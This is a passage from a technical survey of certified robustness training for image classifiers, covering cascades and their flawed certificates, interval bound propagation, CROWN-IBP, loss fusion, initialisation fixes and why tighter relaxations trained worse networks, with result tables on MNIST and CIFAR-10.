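The noise from the random vectors raised the guaranteed error only slightly. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the small network had a guaranteed error of 4.48% after exact training and 4.99% after training with 50 random vectors. Ten vectors gave comparable results, and each epoch (one pass through the training set) took less than a minute and under 700 megabytes of memory. The gap between training and test error shrank, which Wong and colleagues attribute to the added variance. A larger network lowered the guaranteed error to 3.67%.

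Training can still be slow even if computation grows in proportion to network size. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) timed the small MNIST network on one graphics processor. An epoch took 1.5 seconds with normal training, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with 50 random vectors. They could not scale the random-vector method to the largest of their own three networks, which had 230,000 hidden units.

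### Networks with skip connections

Wong and Kolter had derived their backward pass for networks in which each layer receives only the output of the previous one. Residual networks (ResNets), by then standard in image recognition, also have skip connections, which add the output h of an earlier layer to the output F(h) of a later one, giving y = h + F(h).

Wong and colleagues rebuilt the dual out of separate pieces, one for each operation in the network. Each piece consists of a rule for sending coefficients backwards and a term for the bound. They derive both from the operation's Fenchel conjugate:

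f*(y) = max over x of [ x·y − f(x) ]

The conjugate of f at y is the most by which the linear function x·y can exceed f(x). Any upper bound on the conjugates gives a valid bound on the margin. The conjugate is exact for linear layers. For ReLUs, the triangle relaxation gives the same factors of 0, 1 and u/(u − l) as before. At a skip connection, the coefficient of h is the coefficient of y plus the term passed back through F, so the dual network also has a skip connection, in the opposite direction. Software can assemble these pieces automatically for any architecture, much as it assembles gradients.

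Some components that help ordinary training make certification harder. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's inputs so that they centre on zero, where ReLUs are most likely to be unstable. Wong and colleagues found that batch normalisation can speed up convergence but loosens the bound.

### CIFAR-10 with a single network

These changes made it possible to train networks of realistic depth on CIFAR-10. The table gives the results for single networks, with errors converted to accuracies. Wong and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius.

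| Network | Hidden units | Standard accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Certified accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Standard accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Certified accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,244 | 61.09% | 47.25% | 27.76% | 20.75% |
| Large | 62,464 | 68.72% | 53.41% | 19.44% | 16.57% |
| ResNet | 107,496 | 68.28% | 53.89% | 28.67% | 21.78% |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the best guaranteed error for a single network was 46.11%. Wong and colleagues put the previous best at 80%. Training the ResNet took 1,685 seconds per epoch, or about 28 hours for 60 epochs.

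Results at the larger radius were poor. The ResNet's guaranteed error was 78.22%, and it misclassified 71.33% of the images even without a perturbation. The best adversarially trained network of the time had an empirical error of about 53% at this radius and a standard accuracy of 87.30%. Only the standard accuracies of the two networks are directly comparable, because the 53% comes from an attack and the 78.22% from a proof. The CIFAR-10 network that Dvijotham and colleagues trained with learned multipliers also had higher standard and certified accuracy than the ResNet, though at the slightly smaller radius of 0.03.

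Extra capacity did not help reliably either. At 8/255, the large network was worse than the small one, which has a tenth as many hidden units. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the bound. In a network with one hidden layer, the loss contains the term ε‖W₁D₁W₂‖₁, where W₁ and W₂ are the weights and D₁ holds the ReLU factors. This term penalizes large weights, and raising ε from 2/255 to 8/255 makes the penalty four times as strong. As in the earlier MNIST network, many filters end up at exactly zero, so some of the network's capacity goes unused.

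### Cascades

Since a single network left much of its capacity unused, Wong and colleagues trained several in sequence. They trained the first network as usual, removed the training images it certified, trained a second network on the rest, and repeated. At test time, they ran the networks on each image in the same order, took the answer from the first network that could certify its own prediction, and counted that answer as certified.

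At 2/255, a cascade of ResNets had a reported guaranteed error of 36.41%, almost ten percentage points below the single ResNet. At 8/255, the cascade lowered guaranteed error from 78.22% to 70.95%, which the paper rounds to 71% and compares with 53% for adversarial training. Standard accuracy at 2/255 fell from 68.28% to 64.07%, just above the cascade's reported certified accuracy of 63.59%.

That last number is not directly comparable with results for single networks, because a cascade's certificate does not prove the same thing as a single network's. It looks close to a recent single-network result, the 66.04% certified accuracy of the better of the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 in the 2026 verification competition.

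Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, showed that a cascade can certify an answer that a permitted perturbation changes, even if every network in it has a sound verifier. Their proof is a counterexample with two classifiers, and a version of it fits on a number line. Let the input be a single number v, and let ε = 1:

- Classifier A answers "cat" if v is negative and "dog" otherwise. Its verifier certifies an answer whenever no point within 1 of v gets a different one. It therefore certifies "cat" for v < −1 and "dog" for v ≥ 1, and nothing in between.
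- Classifier B answers "cat" everywhere, so its verifier certifies every point.

At v = 0.5, A cannot certify its answer, so the cascade uses B and returns "cat" with a certificate. That certificate is false, because at v = 1.2, only 0.7 away, A certifies "dog" and the cascade returns "dog". The cascade certifies every point on the line, although its answer changes at v = 1.

Both verifiers are correct about their own classifiers. B's output is constant around 0.5, but neither verifier checks that B is still the network used after the perturbation. A sound certificate would also have to rule out any point in the box where an earlier network is used instead and gives a different output.

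Mangal and colleagues turned the counterexample into an attack that uses PGD to look for a nearby image where an earlier network certifies a different class, or where no network certifies anything and the last one gives a wrong default answer. They ran it on the cascades that Wong and colleagues had released, whose accuracies differ somewhat from the published ones.

| Dataset and ε | Network design | Best single network, certified accuracy | Cascade, claimed certified accuracy | Cascade, accuracy under attack |
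|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 95.55% | 96.27% | 13.27% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large | 58.02% | 65.50% | 9.65% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 46.43% | 56.65% | 50.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 16.04% | 20.83% | 17.15% |

On MNIST, the cascades' claimed guarantees were almost useless. On CIFAR-10, the attack refuted 10% to 18% of the certificates for correctly classified images. Mangal and colleagues conclude that a cascade is almost always less robust than its best member. Their MNIST results at these radii support this, but on CIFAR-10 the cascade's accuracy under attack stayed above the best member's certified accuracy in every case. A stronger attack might lower the cascade's accuracy further, so it is unclear whether the CIFAR-10 cascades improved robustness.

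They did not attack the ResNet cascade that produced the 36.41% figure, because the public release contained only one of its networks, so that figure has neither a valid proof nor a measured correction. The single ResNet's certified accuracy of 53.89% is the result to compare with later work. It is more than 12 percentage points below that of the 2026 competition network.

Mangal and colleagues combine certified networks soundly by letting them vote. They certify the winning class only if its certified votes outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one rival. Only uncertified networks can change their answer within the box, so the winner stays ahead even if all of them switch to the same rival. In the example at v = 0.5, B's certified vote for "cat" does not outnumber A's uncertified vote, so there is no certificate. Three networks that are each certifiably correct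 on half of the images could reach 75% by voting if two of the three are certifiably correct on each image in that 75%. But Mangal and colleagues found this overlap difficult to achieve on realistic datasets.

### Zonotopes and the view from program analysis

Another group reached larger networks by starting from software verification. Abstract interpretation is a method for proving facts about a program by running it on a whole set of inputs at once. The analysis encloses the set in a simple shape from a family called an abstract domain. For each operation, a rule called an abstract transformer produces a new shape that contains every possible result. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that the classical domains for ordinary programs suit neural networks badly, because networks have many nonlinear steps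 and typically no loops.

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) trained networks through such an analysis in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*. Their system, DiffAI, propagates the shape through the network and computes a worst-case loss from it. It then differentiates the whole calculation, as Wong and Kolter had done with their dual.

The box domain, which stores an interval for each neuron, requires the least computation. In the two-ReLU network, z = 3.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), both ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 2, so intervals can prove only that z ≥ −0.5. Intervals don't record that the two sums share the same inputs and so can never both be 2, because x1 + x2 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and x1 − x2 = 2 requires x2 = −1.

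A zonotope keeps this information. It describes each neuron as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms e₁, e₂ and so on, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1. Here the ReLU inputs are e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂, which is exact. An unstable ReLU needs an approximation. One option is to enclose its graph between two parallel lines, in this case p/2 and p/2 + 1, and to let a new error term cover the space between them:

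ReLU(e₁ + e₂) → (e₁ + e₂)/2 + 1/2 + e₃/2

ReLU(e₁ − e₂) → (e₁ − e₂)/2 + 1/2 + e₄/2

In the sum of the two outputs, e₂ cancels and leaves e₁ + 1 + e₃/2 + e₄/2. This is at most 3, so z ≥ 0.5, the same bound the dual gave. The two bounds match because Wong and Kolter's fixed α produces the same two parallel lines.

Zonotopes also share the dual's computational problem, because every unstable neuron adds an error term that the analysis has to carry through all later layers. Hybrid zonotopes limit this growth by giving each neuron its own interval in addition to the shared terms. A ReLU's approximation error can go into that interval, so the number of shared terms stays fixed. This loses no precision in the small example, because e₃ and e₄ each affect only one neuron. In a deeper network, one neuron feeds many others, and the intervals don't record that their errors come from the same source.

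The same group applied abstract interpretation to large networks. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presented DeepZ, a verifier that handled networks with up to 88,500 hidden units and accounted for floating-point rounding. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019) extended DiffAI to ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100, and added layers that adjust the precision of the analysis at chosen points in the network.

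DiffAI offered several transformers with different balances of speed and precision, which left open how much precision training needs. Gowal and colleagues disputed the idea that higher certified accuracy required tighter bounds that take more computation, an idea they thought the results from DiffAI and the learned multipliers suggested. Both projects had also tried plain intervals, but Gowal and colleagues found that training on intervals is unstable without a suitable loss and a gradual increase in the radius. Poor results with intervals could therefore have come from the training procedure rather than the loose bounds.

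## Interval bounds and training schedules, 2018–2021

Gowal and colleagues kept the loosest relaxation, plain intervals, and changed how they trained networks with it. Their version of interval bound propagation (IBP) cut the reported guaranteed error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by about ten percentage points, although part of that gain came from a training component the paper did not describe. Much of the work over the next three years aimed to stabilize and shorten IBP training.

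### Interval arithmetic, layer by layer

Write each interval as a centre μ plus or minus a radius r. At the input, μ is the image and every entry of r is ε. A layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The signs drop out of the second line because, in the worst case, every input moves in whichever direction pushes the output further. A ReLU never decreases, so it turns an interval from l to u into one from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0). Bounding the whole network takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes.

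For the two-ReLU network, z = 3.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), the steps are:

1. The input has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1).
2. Each ReLU input has centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so it lies between −2 and 2.
3. Each ReLU output lies between 0 and 2, which is centre 1 and radius 1.
4. The margin has centre 3.5 − 1 − 1 = 1.5 and radius 1 + 1 = 2.

The lower bound is again −0.5, which proves nothing, whereas the linear relaxation gave 0.5.

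Training can remove this looseness by changing the weights. If x2 has weight w, then z = 3.5 − ReLU(x1 + w·x2) − ReLU(x1 − w·x2). For every w from 0 to 1, the true minimum is 1.5, but the interval bound is 1.5 − 2w. Using gradient descent to raise this bound therefore lowers w. Once w falls below 0.75, the bound is positive, which proves robustness. At w = 0 the bound is exact, but the network ignores x2, which makes it less accurate if x2 helps tell other images apart.

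Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, describe IBP as ordinary training of an augmented network. This network takes the two images x − ε and x + ε as inputs and outputs lower bounds on the margins. If it classifies an image correctly, the original network is provably robust on that image.

### The margin, the loss and the schedules

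The obvious way to bound a margin is to bound both class scores and subtract the rival's highest value from the true class's lowest. That allows the same hidden neuron to be low for one score and high for the other. Suppose a hidden neuron h lies between 0 and 2, the true class scores h + 1 and the rival scores h. The scores range from 1 to 3 and from 0 to 2, so subtraction gives a margin of at least −1, although the real margin is always 1. Gowal and colleagues merge the subtraction into the weights of the last layer and compute the interval of the margin directly, which gives exactly 1. (The −0.5 above already benefits from this.)

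The effect depends on network size. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, Gowal and colleagues trained each variant ten times and compared median guaranteed errors. With cross-entropy, the direct margin lowered the error from 25.67% to 24.94% for their small network, but only from 16.39% to 16.33% for their large one. With softplus, a loss used in earlier work, the small network's error fell more, from 30.09% to 26.21%. Larger networks seem able to adapt to the cruder bound.

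The training loss mixes two cross-entropies:

L = κ · (loss on the unperturbed image) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case margins from the intervals)

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 1/2 or 0, depending on which works better. Meanwhile, the radius ε starts at 0, where the two losses are identical, and rises linearly to its final value. On CIFAR-10, training ran for 100,000 steps. The first 5,000 were normal training, and ε rose over the next 50,000.

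Raising ε gradually is essential. Without it, none of the networks trained successfully on MNIST at ε = 0.4. The best accuracy was 11.35%, exactly the share of 1s among the test images, so the network was probably giving every image the same answer. Training easily produces such a network because the intervals in a randomly initialised network are so wide that the margins at the unperturbed image hardly affect the loss, and the quickest way to lower the loss is to make the output depend less on the input. With a tiny ε, the intervals start narrow, and training can keep them narrow while the network still classifies images.

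The final training radius can also exceed the one used in the test. Gowal and colleagues trained at 0.4 for MNIST at ε = 0.3, and used a radius 10% larger than the test radius on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attributed the benefit on MNIST to reduced overfitting. One of their networks, trained at ε = 0.1 with a related method, had a guaranteed error of 0.01% on the training images and 5.63% on the test images. A small penalty on the absolute size of the weights cut the test error to 3.60%, so a larger radius probably helps partly because it also limits the size of the weights.

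### Results, and whether others could reproduce them

These papers call the guaranteed error "verified error". Gowal and colleagues computed it with an exact solver, allowing ten minutes per image before falling back on a linear program, and counted an image as attackable if both failed. They also reported the verified error from interval bounds alone. The last column gives the best earlier result for a single network at the same radius in their main comparison. Their appendix also lists lower MNIST errors of 3.4% at ε = 0.1 and 18.0% at ε = 0.3 from Mirman and colleagues, who tested only 500 images.

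| Dataset | ε | Clean error | PGD error | Guaranteed error, exact solver | Guaranteed error, intervals only | Earlier guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% | 2.92% | 3.67% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% | 8.21% | 19.32% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 14.82% | 32.46% | 37.60% | 39.35% | 37.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% | 55.88% | 46.11% |
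| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% | 68.44% | 78.22% |

At the larger radii, the intervals alone proved almost as much as the exact solver did. Training had made them tight, although Wong and Kolter had found them too wide to be useful on a random network. At 2/255, the intervals proved nearly six percentage points less than the solver, and this was the only radius where IBP clearly did worse than the linear relaxation.

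Some of the remaining gap between the PGD error and the guaranteed error comes from the attack missing misclassifications that exist. For one MNIST image of an eight, 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts found no misclassification within ε = 0.1. The exact solver found a perturbation within that limit that made the network classify the image as a two. The perturbation was in a corner of the box of allowed perturbations, and over much of the box the gradient did not point toward it.

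Gowal and colleagues also trained a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with the images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255 the guaranteed error was 93.87%, lower than the 99.9% error from giving every image the same answer. The clean error was 84.04%, compared with 48.84% after normal training, so the result showed that the method could run at this scale but not that it worked well.

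Part of the improvement came from size, because IBP takes little computation. An epoch on the small MNIST network took 3.5 seconds, where the random-vector method of Wong and colleagues took two minutes. But size does not explain everything. Gowal and colleagues also trained the two architectures that Wong and colleagues had used on CIFAR-10:

| ε | Network | Guaranteed error, linear relaxation | Guaranteed error, IBP |
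|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Small | 52.75% | 56.43% |
| 2/255 | Medium | 46.59% | 54.78% |
| 8/255 | Small | 79.25% | 72.93% |
| 8/255 | Medium | 83.43% | 72.33% |

With equal architectures, training with the tighter relaxation produces better networks at the small radius but worse ones at the large radius. So training with a bound that is looser at every step can produce a better final guarantee, and nobody could explain why at the time.

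IBP's published guaranteed error of 68.44% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (67.96% with the exact solver) proved hard to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues, whose co-authors included Gowal and another author of the IBP paper, used the same code and matched the MNIST results. They learned from Gowal and colleagues that the CIFAR-10 result had needed an extra adversarial training loss based on PGD. Without that loss, the guaranteed error was 73.52% by intervals and 72.91% by the exact solver. Better schedules lowered the interval figure to 70.81%. Even without the extra loss, IBP was clearly ahead of the 78.22% from linear relaxation, but the 72.91% obtained before the schedules were improved was barely ahead of the 73.33% that Dvijotham and colleagues had obtained with learned multipliers at a slightly smaller radius.

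### CROWN and the choice of lower line

Zhang and colleagues used a tighter bound to stabilize early training. They took it from CROWN, a verification method published in 2018. DeepPoly, which the group behind DeepZ published a year later, computes the same bounds for ReLU networks. Today's leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, build on both methods.

CROWN uses the same kind of backward pass as Wong and Kolter, and differs in the lower line αp for an unstable ReLU. Wong and Kolter always set α = u/(u − l), while CROWN chooses for each neuron:

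α = 1 if u > |l|, and α = 0 otherwise

This choice minimises the area between the upper and lower lines. If a neuron's input ranges from −1 to 3, Wong and Kolter use α = 3/4 and the area is 3, while CROWN uses α = 1 and the area is 2. For the margin 3.5 + ReLU(x1 + x2), the fixed slope of 1/2 gave a bound of 2.5. CROWN sets α = 0, which raises the bound to 3.5, the true minimum. The bound on the original two-ReLU margin uses only upper lines, so it stays at 0.5.

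The smallest area does not always give the best final bound. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks with IBP and then certified them in three ways:

| Dataset | ε | Guaranteed error, Wong and Kolter's dual | Guaranteed error, CROWN | Guaranteed error, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 8.90% | 7.05% | 5.83% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 97.77% | 65.26% | 10.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 62.94% | 60.83% | 58.75% |
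| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.44% | 82.68% | 73.34% |

On these networks, interval bounds prove the most, although they are supposedly the loosest. A single neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose the margin is ReLU(p) + 0.5, with p anywhere from −2 to 3. A ReLU's output is never negative, so intervals give a lower bound of 0.5, which is the true minimum. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line αp. It sets α = 1 because 3 > 2, which gives −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. With α = 0 it would also have found 0.5. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, proved that CROWN with suitable lines is always at least as tight as intervals. The failure in the table therefore comes from the rule for choosing α, and a verifier that searches for good slopes can avoid it.

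### CROWN-IBP

Full CROWN is too slow for training because, like Wong and Kolter's method, it finds l and u for every hidden neuron with a separate backward calculation. In a network with L layers of n neurons, this takes on the order of L·n times as long as a forward pass. Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP gets l and u from intervals and runs the backward calculation only from the final margins. With ten classes, that takes at most about ten times as long as a forward pass.

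The intervals have already produced a lower bound on each margin by then, so training can use a weighted average of the two:

margin bound = β · (CROWN-IBP bound) + (1 − β) · (interval bound)

Both are valid lower bounds, so their average is valid too. In the two-ReLU network they are 0.5 and −0.5, and β = 1/2 gives 0. Zhang and colleagues start with β = 1 and lower it to 0 while ε rises. Early on, the backward bound keeps the loss within a reasonable range. By the time ε stops rising, training has made the intervals tight, so the two bounds nearly coincide. The rest of the training uses intervals alone. The one exception is CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where β stays at 1 because linear relaxations had done better than IBP there.

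The table compares the two methods on Gowal and colleagues' large architecture. For each method it shows the κ schedule with the lowest guaranteed error.

| Dataset | ε | Clean error, IBP | Guaranteed error, IBP | Clean error, CROWN-IBP | Guaranteed error, CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.12% | 8.47% | 1.82% | 7.02% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 2.74% | 14.80% | 2.17% | 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 39.22% | 55.19% | 28.48% | 46.03% |
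| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 58.43% | 70.81% | 54.02% | 66.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 68.97% | 78.12% | 66.06% | 76.80% |

CROWN-IBP improves both errors in every row. The gain is largest at 2/255, where CROWN-IBP barely matches the linear relaxation's 46.11%. In that row, Zhang and colleagues certified the IBP networks with intervals, which give a weaker certificate than the backward bound they used for the CROWN-IBP networks.

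The weight κ controls a tradeoff between clean error and guaranteed error. At 8/255, ending with κ = 1/2 instead of 0 lowers CROWN-IBP's clean error from 54.02% to 45.47% but raises its guaranteed error from 66.94% to 69.55%. Readers can therefore learn little about a method from a single pair of errors unless they also know how κ was set. Zhang and colleagues varied κ for both IBP and CROWN-IBP. At a guaranteed error of 70%, IBP had a clean error of about 55% and CROWN-IBP about 45%.

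CROWN-IBP also fails less often. Zhang and colleagues trained a range of smaller architectures, since a good result on one network could be luck. Among eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, with κ falling to 1/2, guaranteed error ranged from 74.84% to 97.93% for IBP and from 73.48% to 76.66% for CROWN-IBP. When the ramp was short, IBP failed to converge on some architectures under pure worst-case training, with κ = 0 from the start.

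On one of the medium CIFAR-10 networks, training took 23 minutes with IBP, 69 minutes with CROWN-IBP and 14 hours with Wong and colleagues' random-vector method. Training the large network for 3,200 epochs on four GPUs took about 25 hours with CROWN-IBP and 11 hours with IBP.

### Loss fusion

The backward pass in CROWN-IBP carries one margin for each rival class. That is nine on CIFAR-10 but 199 on TinyImageNet, and the time and memory grow in proportion. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, removed this dependence with a technique called loss fusion. It treats the loss itself as the output of the network and bounds that one number. For margins zⱼ against each rival j, the cross-entropy is

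log(1 + Σ exp(−zⱼ))

The logarithm is an increasing function, so an upper bound on the sum of exponentials also gives an upper bound on its logarithm. Between any two points on an exponential curve, the curve lies below the straight line joining them. Once each margin has a lower and an upper bound, a straight line can therefore replace each exponential, and the sum becomes one linear function of the scores. A single backward pass bounds this function, regardless of the number of classes.

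Xu and colleagues reported a roughly hundredfold gain in training efficiency, and were the first to train with linear relaxations on TinyImageNet and downscaled ImageNet. Their software library, auto_LiRPA, automatically derives linear bounds for general network architectures. Researchers had mostly programmed these bounds by hand for each type of network.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training with loss fusion reached a guaranteed error of 66.62% after 2,000 epochs, slightly better than the original CROWN-IBP. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, it reached 84.14%. But when *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared the fused loss with separate margins on CNN7 over only 160 epochs, fusion raised the guaranteed error from 68.02% to 76.11%. At 2/255, with the linear bound used until the end, fusion raised it from 43.61% to 60.44%. Fusion seems to suit long schedules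 and settings with so many classes that there is no alternative.

### Why intervals explode at the start

By 2020 each training step was fast, but training took thousands of epochs, a large share of them spent raising ε. In *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Morawiecki, Spurek and colleagues (2020) added a term to the IBP loss to make training faster and more stable. Shi and colleagues investigated why ε had to be raised so slowly and found that one reason was the random initial weights.

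Take a layer in which each neuron has n inputs. Its interval widths are |W| times the widths of its inputs, so on average they grow by a factor of n times the mean absolute weight. A ReLU then halves the average width, because at the start its input is as likely to be negative as positive. From one layer to the next, the widths therefore grow by

(n/2) · E|W|

where E|W| is the mean absolute weight. Standard initialisations use weights of a size around 1/√n. That keeps ordinary values stable, because n random terms with mixed signs largely cancel and add up to only about √n times the size of one term. Interval widths are all positive and cannot cancel, so they grow in proportion to √n.

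For Xavier initialisation, the default in the earlier CROWN-IBP work, the factor is √n/4. In CNN7 it is 1.3 for the first layer, where n = 27, and 45 for the fully connected hidden layer, where n = 32,768. The factors for all the hidden layers multiply to more than 100,000, so a perturbation of a few brightness steps produces intervals far wider than any difference between class scores. Kaiming initialisation, another common choice, has even larger factors. In Shi and colleagues' tests, it gave a guaranteed error of 68.07%, compared with 67.01% for Xavier.

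Their remedy is to draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation

σ = √(2π)/n

The mean absolute value of such a weight is σ·√(2/π) = 2/n, so the growth factor is exactly 1 in every layer. However, the ordinary values now shrink from layer to layer, which can slow progress in the early epochs, when ε is small and training is close to normal.

### Dead neurons, batch normalisation and two penalties

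The other problem Shi and colleagues identified is that training on intervals favours neurons that are always off. A ReLU that is off throughout the box outputs exactly 0, so its interval has no width and adds nothing to the looseness of later layers, whereas one that is on passes its whole interval forward. A neuron that is off for every image is dead, meaning it carries no information and receives no gradient. Lyu and colleagues also observed that most neurons die during IBP training. A shorter ramp makes the problem worse.

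Batch normalisation had loosened the bound of Wong and colleagues, but here it counteracts training's tendency to turn almost every neuron off. It does this by centring each neuron's inputs on zero, using averages from the unperturbed images. On CNN7 at 8/255, adding batch normalisation reduced the share of neurons that were always off from 90.57% to 75.90% and raised the share that were always on from 7.37% to 21.30%. Shi and colleagues put it in every layer, including the fully connected one, whereas earlier networks had it in some layers at most.

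They also added two penalties to the loss while ε rises. One applies when the average interval in a layer is more than twice as wide as at the input. The other compares how much the always-on and always-off neurons contribute to the layer's mean and variance, and applies when one group contributes more than twice as much as the other. The weight on both penalties falls to zero as ε reaches its final value, so the last phase is plain IBP.

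The following results are averages over five runs of CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The schedule had 160 epochs: one of normal training, 80 with ε rising and 79 with ε at its full value.

| Training | Clean error | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|
| IBP without batch normalisation | 57.08% | 69.43% |
| Batch normalisation after convolutions only | 57.21% | 69.21% |
| Batch normalisation in every layer | 53.80% | 67.01% |
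| The same, with the new initialisation | 54.59% | 67.63% |
| The same, with both penalties but the old initialisation | 52.45% | 66.34% |
| All changes together | 51.72% | 65.58% |

More than half of the improvement comes from one batch normalisation step, the one after the fully connected hidden layer, where the intervals widen most. The new initialisation does not help by itself and contributes less than a percentage point once the penalties are in place. Shi and colleagues attribute its weak effect partly to batch normalisation, which rescales each layer anyway. The initialisation helped more in a deeper network on TinyImageNet, where the interval bounds explode more severely.

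The third row is also relevant to the attempts to reproduce the original IBP result. Plain IBP with better-placed normalisation reached 67.01% in 160 epochs without an adversarial loss, which is lower than the 68.44% that Gowal and colleagues reported after 3,200 epochs with one.

### Shorter schedules and what they achieved

The table compares training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The times are for the same type of graphics processor, and the architectures differ slightly.

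| Method | Epochs | Processor-hours | Clean error | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, as rerun for the CROWN-IBP comparison | 3,200 | 45 | 58.43% | 70.81% |
| CROWN-IBP | 3,200 | 101 | 54.02% | 66.94% |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 2,000 | 58 | 53.71% | 66.62% |
| IBP with Shi and colleagues' changes | 160 | 2.6 | 51.72% | 65.58% |

A training run that had taken four processors most of a day or longer now took one processor under three hours and gave a better result. This made it practical to repeat experiments and report averages, which earlier papers had rarely done for their main CIFAR-10 results. The best single run reached 65.03%.

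The gain in robustness was much smaller than the gain in speed. Certified accuracy at 8/255 rose from the 32.04% that Gowal and colleagues reported in 2018 to an average of 34.42% in 2021. On TinyImageNet, 80 epochs were enough to lower the certified error from 84.14% to 82.36%, but the clean error rose from 72.18% to 74.29%.

The changes did little for CROWN-IBP. Batch normalisation improved it, but the initialisation and the penalties made no significant difference, probably because its bounds are already tight at the start and do not favour dead neurons as strongly as IBP's do. At 2/255, the linear relaxation still had an advantage. CROWN-IBP with β held at 1 and no loss fusion reached a guaranteed error of 43.61%, compared with 47.15% for the improved IBP.

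## Why tighter relaxations trained worse networks

At large radii, networks trained with interval bounds reach higher certified accuracy than networks trained with tighter relaxations, even though intervals certify almost nothing on an ordinary network. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) measured this paradox for five relaxations and explained it by how the bounds change when the weights change. Gradient descent depends on this behavior, but a verifier does not, because it works with fixed weights.

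### Tightness scores and trained networks

To score tightness, Jovanović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network normally on MNIST, then tried to certify it on the test images with each relaxation at 100 radii between 0 and 0.07. The score is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, which can be at most 7 (100% over a range of 0.07). They then trained the same architecture with each relaxation for ε = 0.3 and certified each network with the relaxation it was trained on.

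| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified accuracy after training, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Hybrid zonotope (hBox) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, with β = 1 throughout | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ, equivalent to Wong and Kolter's dual | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN, equivalent to DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Apart from the last two rows, certified accuracy falls as tightness rises. Across four datasets, IBP had the highest certified accuracy in five of six combinations of dataset and architecture. Its lead over CROWN-IBP is less certain on fully connected networks. On MNIST, the 74.0% reported for IBP was the best of ten random seeds. The ten averaged 70.7%, close to the 70.5% that CROWN-IBP reached in a single run. For the convolutional network in the table, the ten IBP runs averaged 86.1% and varied little, so IBP's lead there is real.

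The comparison between IBP and hBox shows that the problem lies in training. hBox is provably tighter than IBP for every choice of weights, so with the weights that give IBP its best possible certified accuracy, hBox certifies at least as many images. A perfect optimiser would therefore do at least as well with hBox as with IBP, but gradient descent did worse with hBox.

Certifying each network with the relaxation used to train it might distort the comparison, because training fits a network to one particular bound, as Raghunathan and colleagues had already found. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) removed this problem by certifying every network with the same complete verifier. On a small MNIST network at ε = 0.3, IBP still led with 77.23%, followed by CROWN-IBP (70.55%), DeepPoly (66.69%) and hBox (57.86%).

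The paradox mostly disappears at small radii. On the fully connected MNIST network at ε = 0.1, Jovanović and colleagues certified 92.5% of images after training with DeepZ and 89.5% after training with IBP. An explanation therefore has to account for the radius as well as the relaxation.

### Jumps in the bound

Some relaxations make the training loss discontinuous, so that a tiny change in a weight can change the loss abruptly. Balauca and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one neuron and one adjustable parameter w:

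y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1]

The ReLU's input ranges from w − 1 to w + 1, so the neuron is unstable when w is between −1 and 1. DeepPoly's choice of lower line switches at w = 0:

- If w ≤ 0, the lower line is zero, and the lower bound on y is 1.
- If w > 0, the lower line is x + w, which can be as low as w − 1, and the lower bound on y is w.

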